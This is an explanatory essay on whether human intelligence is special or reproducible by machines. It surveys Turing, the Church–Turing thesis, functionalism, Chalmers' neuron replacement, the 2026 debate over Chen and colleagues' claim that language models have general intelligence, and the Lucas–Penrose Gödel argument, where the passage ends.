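# Is human intelligence special, or can machines reproduce it?

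## What it means to call human intelligence special

Human intelligence is the capacity of people to reason, learn, use language, make plans and deal with new situations. People have long asked whether a machine could have the same capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) recounts that Thomas Hobbes described reasoning in 1651 as a kind of adding and subtracting. Hobbes also asked why automata driven by springs and wheels should not count as having an artificial life. Electronic computers made the question practical in the 1940s, and the language programs of the 2020s have brought it to the general public.

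People who doubt that machines can match human intelligence often call it special, and their opponents accuse them of putting it on a pedestal. "Pedestal" is an informal term with no settled meaning in philosophy or computer science. The accusation is that they treat human intelligence as beyond comparison, and so rule out or discount in advance whatever a machine can do. The people accused may well reject this description.

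### Four claims behind one word

Calling human intelligence "special" can mean that no other animal has the same kind of intelligence. It can also mean that no machine could reproduce it, even in principle. A more modest claim is that a machine could reproduce it, but only with more energy, data, time or money than anyone could provide. Some people instead make a claim about value, that human beings matter in a way machines do not, however clever machines become. Debates often confuse these claims, but a person can hold any one of them and deny the rest.

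The mathematician Alan Turing came close to holding only the claim about animals. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, compared minds to atomic piles. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a pile above the critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Most minds, he thought, answer an idea with less than one new idea, and a few answer it with a whole theory. Animal minds seemed to him "very definitely subcritical". He saw no barrier to intelligent machines, expected the cost to be manageable, and treated human superiority as something people like to believe in. (His line does not fall neatly between humans and animals, since he put most humans below it as well.)

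A biologist might be convinced that only living nervous tissue can think. She believes that crows and octopuses think, so she doesn't consider humans unique, and she ranks no species above another. She also believes that no amount of money could make silicon think, because it could not turn silicon into tissue. An engineer might disagree completely and believe that a brain, whether a chimpanzee's or a person's, is a physical system that a large enough computer could imitate. He sees nothing sacred in the brain, but he thinks the computer would need its own power station and take a century to hold each conversation.

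The computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the specialness of human intelligence as a matter of value. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk he gave in early 2024 while working on safety at the AI company OpenAI, he predicted that machines will match the best human performance in any contest with suitably objective rules, given enough examples of play and provided that nobody designed the contest to tell humans from machines. He did not predict that they will match everything people do. He argued that people remain special because they are mortal and cannot be rewound. A person commits to one book or one painting, whereas anyone can make a program produce a thousand equally good alternatives. Replying to a reader, he said that he values intelligence in hardware that nobody can copy exactly, a criterion that many animals would also seem to meet.

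### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

Claims about what machines can do in principle usually rely on mathematics from 1936, when Turing described an imaginary device for investigating the extent and limits of what can be computed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* counts it among the foundational models of computer science. A Turing machine has a tape that holds symbols and a control that follows a finite table of instructions. Each instruction specifies what the machine outputs and which state it enters next, given its current state and the symbol it reads. A universal Turing machine can read the table of any other Turing machine from its own tape and imitate it. Almost every modern computer is logically a universal machine with limited memory.

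The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every calculation for which an "effective" method exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for an effective method: it consists of finitely many exact instructions, it produces the result in finitely many steps, a person could carry it out with paper and pencil, and it demands no insight or ingenuity from that person. Some logicians believe they can prove the thesis. Turing himself placed the status of a closely related claim "between a theorem and a definition". Much of the confidence in the thesis comes from the fact that Church's and Turing's definitions look quite different but pick out exactly the same functions.

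In 1936 a "computer" was a person, often a clerk who did sums by rote, and the Church–Turing thesis is about what such a clerk can calculate. Church and Turing's arguments for it were also about clerks, and they don't support claims about brains. Readers often take the thesis to say much more. The philosopher John Searle wrote in 1992 that, given the thesis, it follows trivially that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. Another philosopher, Jack Copeland, uses the name "Church–Turing fallacy" for a closely related mistake, inferring from the thesis that mental processes are computations. Experts make this mistake too. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* is a blog post by a contributor to a 2006 encyclopedia who found the fallacy in their own printed entry on artificial intelligence.

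Extending the argument from clerks to brains requires a claim about physics. The usual candidate is the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, named after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, which holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Physicists broadly suppose something like this, according to *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the thesis an open question. Pour-El and Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying the three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that violates the thesis, although nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. The in-principle case for machine intelligence therefore rests on a widely shared but unproven assumption.

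None of this mathematics guarantees that a computation will be fast. Logicians can test whether a formula is true under all circumstances by writing out a truth table, which is a textbook effective method. The table for n variables has 2ⁿ rows, so ten variables need 1,024 rows and fifty need about a thousand million million. The "extended" Church–Turing thesis, which does deal with efficiency, states that if any device computes a function in time T(n) for an input of size n, a Turing machine can compute it in time (T(n))ᵏ for some fixed k. This is an empirical hypothesis, and computer scientists are still debating whether quantum computers refute it. Even if it holds, the Turing machine may be much slower than the original device. With k = 2, a million steps may become a million million.

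### Functionalism, reductionism and consciousness

Functionalists hold that what makes something a mental state is what it does. On their view, a computer that could imitate everything a brain does would have a mind, or at least nothing about its material would prevent it from having one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* explains the idea by contrasting mousetraps with diamonds. Anything that catches mice is a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring, glue or poison. A diamond has to be carbon in a particular lattice, so a crystal that merely looks and cuts like one is a fake. Functionalists think minds are like mousetraps. In a deliberately simplified version of their view, pain is whatever state bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause worry, wincing and a wish for the state to end.

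The main rival to functionalism is the identity theory, which holds that each type of mental state is a particular type of brain state. Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that octopuses surely feel pain, though their brains are very unlike ours. To defend the theory, he argued, one would have to find a single physical state common to mammals, reptiles and molluscs in pain and absent from everything that cannot feel pain. This remains the most influential argument for functionalism, though resistance to it has grown. A weaker argument is that someone could surely build a thinking machine, so minds cannot depend on brain tissue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this begs the question, because identity theorists dispute that anyone could build such a machine.

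Reductionism is different from functionalism, although people often confuse the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, saying that one thing reduces to another typically implies that the first is nothing over and above the second, as heat is nothing over and above the energy of moving molecules. A reductionist about intelligence therefore holds that it is nothing over and above computation or physical process. A functionalist need not agree, because functionalism leaves it logically possible for something non-physical to play the role of a mental state. Colombo and Piccinini (2023), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, defend the theory that thought is a kind of computation, but add that it still has to be made compatible with, among other things, the way the brain works, consciousness and the tractability of cognition, meaning that a brain must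 be able to finish the computations in time.

Intelligence, for most of this debate, means what a system can do, such as solve a problem, learn a language or find a proof. Consciousness is different: a system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. Searle's best-known thought experiment bears on both. He imagines himself in a room, following a rule book that lets him answer written questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He gives good answers without understanding any of them, so he concludes that running the right program cannot be enough for a mind. Critics reply that the whole system of man, books and paper might understand even if the man does not. The example does make a more modest claim plausible, that good answers alone cannot settle whether a system understands, since a gigantic table listing every possible question with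 its answer would also produce them. Some philosophers accept functionalism for belief and understanding but reject it for sensations, and they could grant that a machine is highly intelligent while denying that it feels anything.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator questions them in writing and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. Typed answers hide looks and voices, so the game tests only intellectual capacities. Turing was asking about imaginable computers rather than the ones then running in Manchester. He predicted that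 in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing knew that passing his imitation game would be some evidence of intelligence, but that failing it would show little. A man pretending to be a computer would be exposed at once by his slow arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass for a person because it thinks differently. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the test aims at average human intelligence, including its mistakes, so a machine that never made any would reveal that it wasn't human.

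Most of Turing's 1950 paper consists of replies to objections, including one based on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems. Another, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, is that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He thought this too flimsy to need refuting and recommended consolation instead. He also suspected that it lay behind more respectable arguments, and that intellectuals felt it most strongly because they value thinking above other human powers. This is a shrewd diagnosis of motive, but it doesn't refute those arguments, because a person can badly want a conclusion and still have a good argument for it.

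Lady Lovelace's objection is more serious. In 1842, she wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, was not meant to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that the evidence available to her did not show what such machines could never do. Since the Engine was a universal computer, it could in principle imitate any digital machine that did turn out to be original. In response to the variant that machines never do anything new, he asked who could be sure that their own original work had not grown from what they were taught, and added that machines often surprised him.

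That last reply is the weakest, since a surprise may show only that the observer was careless, as Turing admitted he was. He gave a better answer at the end of the paper, where he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. He noted that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. If so, the machine is not limited to "what we know how to order it to perform". Today's language models are much closer to this child machine than to Babbage's Engine, because their makers choose a design and a body of text, and the training process determines the rest.

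### What AI will do, and whether it "truly" thinks

Aaronson separates the empirical question of whether AI will equal or surpass people at all tasks, or take over civilization, from the philosophical question of whether it will ever "truly think" or only appear to. Turing's critics often ignore this distinction. A person can answer yes to either question and no to the other. Aaronson complains that people constantly merge the two, above all through what he calls "Justaism". This is the argument that talk of AI taking over is a fantasy because GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, is "justa" next-token predictor (a program that predicts the next word or piece of a word), function approximator, giant autocomplete, or stochastic parrot. When someone told him that GPT only seems to interpret and learn, he answered that it would then only seem to change civilization, implying that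 its effects would be real whether or not it truly thinks.

The logical point behind the joke is sound. "It predicts the next token" accurately describes how a language model produces text, but leaves open how much algebra or chemistry a system might need to have learned in order to predict well. Seth Finkelstein, a reader of the talk, objected that Aaronson had chosen the weakest version of the view. A stronger version would be that GPT has no internal picture of the world, which has testable consequences. Aaronson replied that the weakest version dominates large parts of linguistics, cognitive science and AI ethics. Even if he is right, the stronger version still needs its own answer.

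### Two opposite errors

One error is to dismiss what machines do because people seem incomparable. A form of this error is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a skill as intelligence, or as distinctively human, once a machine has it. Turing noticed something similar in 1950. He wrote that if someone explains how a machine could do one of the things it supposedly never could, listeners will be unimpressed, because any mechanical method strikes them as "rather base". In Aaronson's account, chess was considered the summit of human thought until a computer beat Garry Kasparov, then Go was until a computer beat Lee Sedol, and then the International Mathematical Olympiad took its place. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that this rewrites history. He said that the Kasparov match was no great shock because progress in chess had been gradual, but that nobody was unimpressed,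 and that everybody was surprised by the Go result. Aaronson maintained that he remembered sceptics belittling each milestone as it fell, but conceded that other people had reacted differently. Experiments are needed to establish how common the effect is, because Aaronson and Davis are relying on their own recollections.

A related fault is anthropocentric bias, judging other minds by human standards in a way that hides their abilities. An example would be marking a machine down for not reasoning like a human, even though its own method reaches the answer. Anthropomorphism is the reverse fault of crediting an animal or a machine with human qualities it lacks, for example by taking a chatbot's "I'm sorry" as evidence of regret. Guarding against one makes it easier to fall into the other.

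The opposite error to the pedestal view is to dismiss the difficulty of reproducing human intelligence because people are supposedly "just" machines. It relies on the same word as Justaism. Perhaps a brain is nothing more than its physics, but knowing that would not show an engineer how to build one or what resources it would take, just as calling GPT "just a next-token predictor" does not explain what it can do. Turing said he would be surprised if playing his imitation game well took more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He thought the problem was mainly one of programming. Existing machines were probably fast enough, in his view, and sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might finish the job by hand, though he hoped for a quicker method. By 2024 Aaronson was relaying a different list of requirements from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: some simple ideas about neural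 networks, a massive investment in computing power, a massive investment in training data, and faith that the investments would pay off.

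## The case that human intelligence can be reproduced

People who expect machines to match human intelligence usually start from two facts: brains are physical objects, and evolution produced them without a plan. A short version of their argument appears on the website If Anyone Builds It, in *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a companion to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. The site concedes that there is a lot nobody understands about the brain, which has hundreds of trillions of synapses, but denies that the mysterious parts run on magic. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

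1. The brain is a physical system, and thinking is something it does.
2. A computer could in principle carry out whatever process the brain carries out when it thinks.
3. A process is intelligent because of its organisation, whatever material it runs on.
4. Evolution produced brains with this organisation, with no foresight.
5. Engineers do have foresight, so they can produce the same organisation, or another that does the same work.
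6. Nothing marks the human level as a ceiling, so machines could go beyond it.

The case depends most on the claim that a computer could carry out the brain's processes. Even if the brain is entirely physical, it could do something that no computer can do, in which case an engineer would have to build something like tissue. The claim relies on the unproven Deutsch–Wolfram thesis about simulating physical systems, but probably only on part of it. A brain keeps thinking as it warms up, loses cells or absorbs caffeine, so a simulation need not match it molecule for molecule. Uncomputable physics would matter only if thinking depended on it. *If Anyone Builds It* also argues that even if machines could not copy some part of human reasoning, they might do the same work in another way, just as the chess computer Deep Blue found winning moves very differently from Garry Kasparov.

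### Objections to the physical premises

Some religious critics reject the first step of the argument. In *Can AI Become Just Like Man*, Catholic Answers argues that understanding must be immaterial, because anything purely physical can be interpreted in a huge number of ways. An adding machine's gears, for example, fit the rule of addition, but they fit equally well a different rule that gives the same answers for every number the machine will ever handle. Nothing physical about the machine determines which rule it is following, whereas a person who adds seems definitely to mean addition. A physicalist can reply that meaning comes from how a system uses its symbols and how they connect to the world, or that human meaning is less exact than it feels. Philosophers have not settled the question. Either way, the adding machine gets its sums right, so the argument doesn't limit which problems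 a machine could solve.

The philosopher Edward Feser, on whom Catholic Answers draws, also rejects the claim that organisation is what counts. In a passage that Mind Matters (2019) quotes, he imagines a computer made of Tinkertoys, a children's construction kit. Apart from the designers' intentions, he writes, it is just a bunch of sticks moving around, as stupidly as if someone had thrown them down the stairs. He thinks the same is true of the currents in an electronic computer, and that all the intelligence belongs to the designers and users. But a physicalist can reply that a neuron also understands nothing when it lets charged atoms through its membrane. If a whole made of unintelligent parts can't be intelligent, then neither can a brain, unless it contains something more than its parts. The example will therefore persuade mainly those who already doubt that the brain alone explains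 human intelligence.

### From evolution to engineers

The step from what evolution did to what engineers can do is the least secure. It works as an argument about what is possible, because human brains prove that matter can think and that an unguided process can produce thinking matter. It is much weaker as a forecast. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years, with an enormous number of animals with nervous systems alive in each one. Engineers probably learn more from each attempt, but the argument doesn't establish how much more they need to learn or what the attempts would cost.

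Hindsight weakens the forecast further. Even if human-level intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion, anyone asking how hard it was to evolve would live on such a planet, and their own existence would make it look easy. The early steps toward intelligence were probably not a fluke, since octopuses became good at solving problems even though their ancestors split from ours before either line had much of a brain. The later steps, to grammar and mathematics, are harder to judge because only one living species has taken them.

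The claim that machines could exceed human intelligence looks safer. Human brains have to fit through a pelvis at birth, run on food, and mature within a couple of decades. Machines have none of these limits. However, there may be no single human level to exceed. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues against measuring intelligence on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities in some areas and subhuman abilities in others. If they are right, a machine could be far better at mathematics than any mathematician and still fail at something a child finds easy. Even if machines can surpass people at any given ability, it does not follow that one machine will surpass them at every ability.

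### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

A thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers supports the claim about organisation. Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a tiny silicon device that receives the same signals from its neighbours and sends the same signals on, at the same moments. The neighbouring cells therefore carry on as before. The surgeons replace another neuron, then another, until your whole brain is silicon. At every stage you talk, argue and do arithmetic exactly as you would have without the surgery.

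Chalmers was mainly interested in consciousness. If silicon cannot support experience, then as silicon replaces your neurons, your experience must either vanish with one particular neuron or fade gradually. It seems arbitrary that one cell should matter so much. Fading seems even odder, because you would still insist that a tomato looked bright red when your experience of it had almost gone. Chalmers thought it implausible that someone who reasons perfectly well could be so wrong about their own mind. He concluded that experience depends on organisation and would survive the replacement. His argument rests on plausibility, since the idea that experience fades is not contradictory.

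The thought experiment gives a quicker result for intelligence, because nobody has to guess how anything feels. The silicon person passes the same exams and makes the same jokes. If intelligence depends only on what a system can do, the silicon brain is as intelligent as the old one, and carbon isn't essential. Someone who believes that only nervous tissue can think must then either deny that the device is possible or say that thinking involves more than what a person can do.

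One can reasonably deny that the device is possible, because the story just assumes a device that does everything a neuron contributes. Real neurons respond to hormones, grow and change their connections, and the replacement would have to do all of this too. If any of this depended on uncomputable physics, an ordinary chip couldn't replace a neuron. The thought experiment therefore assumes the claim about computation on which the larger argument depends. It also applies only to faithful copies, which keep the wiring of the brain they replace. Nobody copied a language model's organisation from a brain, so we can't use the thought experiment to decide whether ChatGPT is intelligent.

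### Chen and colleagues' argument from behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), a group of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, argued more directly from what language models do. In their *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they wrote that current models already have general intelligence and that the evidence for this is clear. They also used the industry's term, artificial general intelligence (AGI).

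Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Erika Johnson, writing for their university, they look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. They do not require a system to be perfect, to master every subject, to work the way a human does or to surpass people. Chen told Johnson that no individual human knows everything or solves every problem. Chen and colleagues admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think it is enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

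Their evidence comes in three tiers of increasing difficulty:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make.

In February 2026 they claimed that the best language models meet the first two and argued that the third is a higher standard than we apply to people. Johnson mentions a Turing test from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

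Chen and colleagues argue from performance to intelligence by appealing to how people judge one another. We infer that a colleague understands something from conversation and problem solving, not by looking inside her head, and although no single test is decisive, the evidence accumulates. This is an inference to the best explanation. If a stranger can prove a theorem, translate a poem and plan a journey, the most likely explanation is that she is intelligent. Chen and colleagues think the same inference should hold for a machine with the same record, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

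They reject the objections that an intelligent machine would need a body, would have to learn from as few examples as a child, or would need goals of its own. On goals, they argue that the Oracle of Delphi would count as intelligent even if it spoke only when someone asked it a question. Will Conner, a reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, thought they dismissed this objection much too quickly. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. The Oracle example does not refute this, because he could agree that the Oracle is intelligent but deny that its intelligence is general.

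### Maudlin's look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment at Daily Nous, objected to the definition itself. He pointed out that a large enough look-up table, like the one discussed with Searle's room, could in principle handle any task done through a keyboard. Nobody would call the table intelligent, though its programmers might be. So a system can meet the definition without having any intelligence.

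Nobody could build such a table, because a keyboard with thirty keys can produce more than 10⁸⁸ different messages of sixty characters, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows this but considers it irrelevant, because he is arguing about what "intelligent" means. He is right, since if the table is conceivable, intelligent behaviour and intelligence are different things.

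The table's size matters more for the inference that Chen and colleagues draw, because they are asking what best explains the behaviour of a machine that actually exists. No machine that fits in a building could hold a complete table of answers, so one that copes with questions nobody prepared it for must be working out at least some of its answers. Maudlin responds that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being bigger than the universe, as language models do. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen's group disagree about.

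The table also shows how behaviourism differs from functionalism. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* claim to functionalism. Yet functionalists care about what happens between input and output, and nothing in the table works like a belief or a plan, so a functionalist can deny that it thinks. The table refutes behaviourism, the cruder view that intelligence consists only of behaviour. Chen and colleagues come close to that view when they say that having a model of the world requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things were different.

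### How a system was made

Maudlin's other objection is a bigger problem for Chen and colleagues. When we judge a person intelligent, he argues, we rely on knowing that she has a normal human brain and isn't secretly reading the answers from a phone. We assume that she is doing something like what we do. That assumption is less safe for a computer, which did not grow up or go to school and was built by a large team of engineers. Maudlin compares this to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but a shopper who learns that someone has been making convincing fakes should look harder. He considers this ordinary reasoning from all the evidence, not bias against machines.

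Maudlin says he would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did, so his standard does not favour carbon. He could accept the whole physical argument and still reject the claim about today's language models.

Maudlin is right that origins are evidence. An examiner who finds the answer sheet under a student's desk will think less of a perfect script. Similarly, language models learned from a huge amount of human writing, so a good answer may owe more to a human author than to the model. But an examiner can set new questions, and the less they resemble those on the answer sheet, the less the sheet matters. When another reader asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever persuade him on their own, he said "of course not" and referred to the table. The table shows that behaviour can't guarantee intelligence,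 but Chen and colleagues only need behaviour to be strong evidence, which the table doesn't rule out.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) distinguishes the metaphysical question of what intelligence is from the epistemological question of how we could tell whether something has it. The two are often confused in this debate. He accuses Chen and colleagues of begging the question. Their opening definition is open to this charge because it describes intelligence by the tasks that would normally be evidence for it.

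If origins matter, so does evidence about how the models work. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, recalls a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and then did so with photographs they had never seen. Few would say that the pigeons reasoned as a person would. The paper also cites a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but the models used different criteria. Where the evidence was thin, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts. The study is better evidence than a thought experiment because it compares actual judgements, but it shows only that the models judge differently and are overconfident. People can be overconfident too. The paper's further complaint, that models struggle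 with long tasks, describes the systems of early 2026 and may soon be out of date.

Other findings suggest that language models do more than interpolate, or fill in gaps between examples they have already seen. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the academic philosophy blog Leiter Reports, pointed to models that pick up novel patterns from the text they are given, and to studies that trace the internal circuits responsible. The contributor wrote that explaining these findings as interpolation would be "very strained", but was less optimistic than Chen and colleagues about human-level AI.

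### Is the definition itself human-centred?

Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, found something "shifty" in how Chen and colleagues use their definition. They define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric bias when critics mention tasks that involve moving a body. Story says the disembodied alien in their own example, which talks by radio, might well be intelligent, but it would lack general intelligence by their definition because it would lack some core human abilities, such as motor control.

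Chen and colleagues could reply that they wrote "cognitive tasks", that moving a limb is not one, and that "almost all" allows exceptions. Someone then has to decide which human abilities are cognitive and which exceptions are acceptable, and that decision may determine whether a machine qualifies. Story's objection shows that the olympiad medals and the conversations, though real, can't establish "general intelligence" until someone defends the list of tasks.

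Intelligence can also be defined without reference to humans. Quattrociocchi and colleagues prefer Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition, the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They accuse Chen's group of weakening what AGI used to mean, and they think current systems fail the older standard. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) questions whether human-level intelligence is a single thing, calling it a "complicated grab bag of abilities". On this view, the answer to the title question in *Nature* is yes in one sense and no in another. The post's author also dislikes the shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind science-fiction androids.

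A contributor at Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent. GPT-4 and GPT-5, or two people's separate chats with the same model, count as different beings only because companies and users divide up a mass of electrical activity that way. This makes it awkward to call a model an individual mind. This difficulty matters less for whether machines can reproduce intelligence, because an engineer can measure what a program does without deciding how many thinkers there are.

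### Copernicus, Darwin and Freud

Chen and colleagues end their article by placing Turing alongside Copernicus, who moved humans from the centre of the cosmos, and Darwin, who removed them from a privileged place in nature. Klowden and Tao (2026) develop the comparison in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. They discuss people who give the human intellect an indefinable special status that no imitation could earn. They observe that we are used to other people succeeding through rote memory or lucky guesses, but call a machine a "stochastic parrot" when it does the same. They warn that as machines improve, this attitude risks turning into a "god of the gaps" philosophy, a theological term for a God whose only role is to explain what science has not yet explained.

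Klowden and Tao suggest a Copernican view of the mind, in which human intelligence is one kind among several, as the Earth is one planet among several. It would belong to the same category as artificial intelligence but differ from it in many ways. People could still care most about human intelligence, as they care most about the Earth. Klowden and Tao call this view "one possibility" and don't claim that astronomy proves it.

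*Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, argues that AI is the fourth blow to human self-importance because it shows that intelligence is a functional capacity that machines can have too. The paper credits the idea of a series of such "narcissistic wounds" to Sigmund Freud, and counts among them his argument that the conscious self does not rule its own mind. Its examples of machine intelligence include AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures in hours, and AlphaGo, which beat professional Go players. The paper does not claim that AI is superior to people across the board.

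The simplest argument from these earlier demotions is that people were wrong to think they were special in their location, ancestry and self-knowledge, so they are probably wrong about their intelligence too. But three cases are a small sample, and the people who compiled it were looking for failures. A fair list would include the claims that have survived, such as that no other known species does algebra or builds telescopes. The cases are also very different from each other. The Earth could move like any other planet and still be the only one with life, because we can't learn from its orbit how often life begins.

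Each earlier demotion of humanity rested on its own evidence, not on a count of previous demotions. Cambria and colleagues describe how Galileo saw the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter through his telescope. They call this irrefutable evidence that the Earth was not at the centre, which is too strong. The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's system but were compatible with Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Darwin had to argue from fossils, animal breeding and the distribution of species, because Copernicus's work was not evidence for evolution.

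Darwin's theory does provide evidence, because evolution is part of the explanation of human intelligence. If our minds developed by small changes from those of earlier animals, there is no obvious point at which a non-physical ingredient had to enter. This supports the first and fourth steps of the physical argument, whether or not people were once wrong about the Earth moving. It supports the remaining steps less. Humans and chimpanzees share ancestors, cells and chemistry, but a computer shares none of these with either, so a biologist can accept everything Darwin wrote and still believe that only living tissue thinks.

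Freud's theory adds very little to this case. Much of it is disputed, and a mind that is opaque to itself is not necessarily easier to reproduce. Cambria and colleagues also use Freud to explain their opponents, suggesting that people who treat AI as a mere tool are in denial and that people who imagine it as a rival super-agent are projecting their own fears. Like Turing's "heads in the sand" diagnosis, this explanation doesn't show whether either group is mistaken.

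People have often found it obvious that they stood apart from the rest of nature, and that history is a reason to give little weight to the feeling, by itself, that no machine could think. The "god of the gaps" charge applies to anyone whose whole case is a list of things machines can't do yet, but not to Feser, who would deny that a machine understood anything even if it could do everything on the list.

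## Mathematical arguments that no machine can match human thought

The physical case for machine intelligence assumes that a computer could carry out whatever process the brain uses to think. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to refute this assumption with a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, arguing that no computer could match a human mathematician. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues grant the assumption but think it has little practical value, because training a program to behave like a person would take an astronomical amount of time. Both arguments start from real theorems, and their critics mostly dispute how those theorems apply to people.

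### Uncomputable, too costly and unlearnable

A problem is uncomputable if no program solves every case of it, however much time and memory the program has. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this for all programs.

Other problems are computable but take too long to solve. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. If n is 100, a program that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes almost at once. A program that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

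Proofs that a problem is intractable usually depend on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine (2023) explains the difference with sudoku, where checking a finished grid is easy but finding the solution seems to require trying many possibilities. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP, so if P ≠ NP, no NP-hard problem has a fast method. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody had proved it by June 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) asked whether an AI might soon do so.

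A task can also need little computation but be hard to learn from examples. A computer can encrypt a message almost instantly, but if the cipher is good, someone who sees only the encrypted messages will never learn to produce them. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts doubts about language models using distinctions like this one. He counts the argument from Gödel's theorem as a claim about uncomputability and van Rooij's as a claim about learning. He finds that many other sceptical arguments are also about learning, even when they seem to rule machines out altogether.

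### Gödel's theorem

Gödel's theorem of 1931 is about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, all so exact that a machine could check any proof. A formal system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation from it. Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, there is a true sentence of arithmetic, G, that F cannot prove.

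He did this by giving every formula and every proof a code number. Claims about what F can prove then become claims about whole numbers, which F can express. Gödel constructed G so that it is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F did contain a proof of G, F could also prove that this proof exists, which amounts to the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

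Adding G to the axioms creates a new formal system with its own unprovable sentence, and adding that sentence creates another, without end. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This second theorem matters for the replies to Lucas.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued that the theorem makes it impossible for any machine to be a complete model of a mind. Penrose brought a similar argument to a wide audience in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The basic reasoning is as follows:

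1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly what a particular mathematician can prove. The statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician is consistent, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its sentence G.
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning, and so she can see that G is true.
5. She can therefore establish something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step.
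6. The same reasoning works for any other machine, so no machine can match her.

Lucas thought of this as a contest. His opponent proposes a machine, and Lucas finds a sentence that it cannot prove. If the opponent adds that sentence to the machine's axioms, Lucas finds another sentence that the new machine cannot prove.

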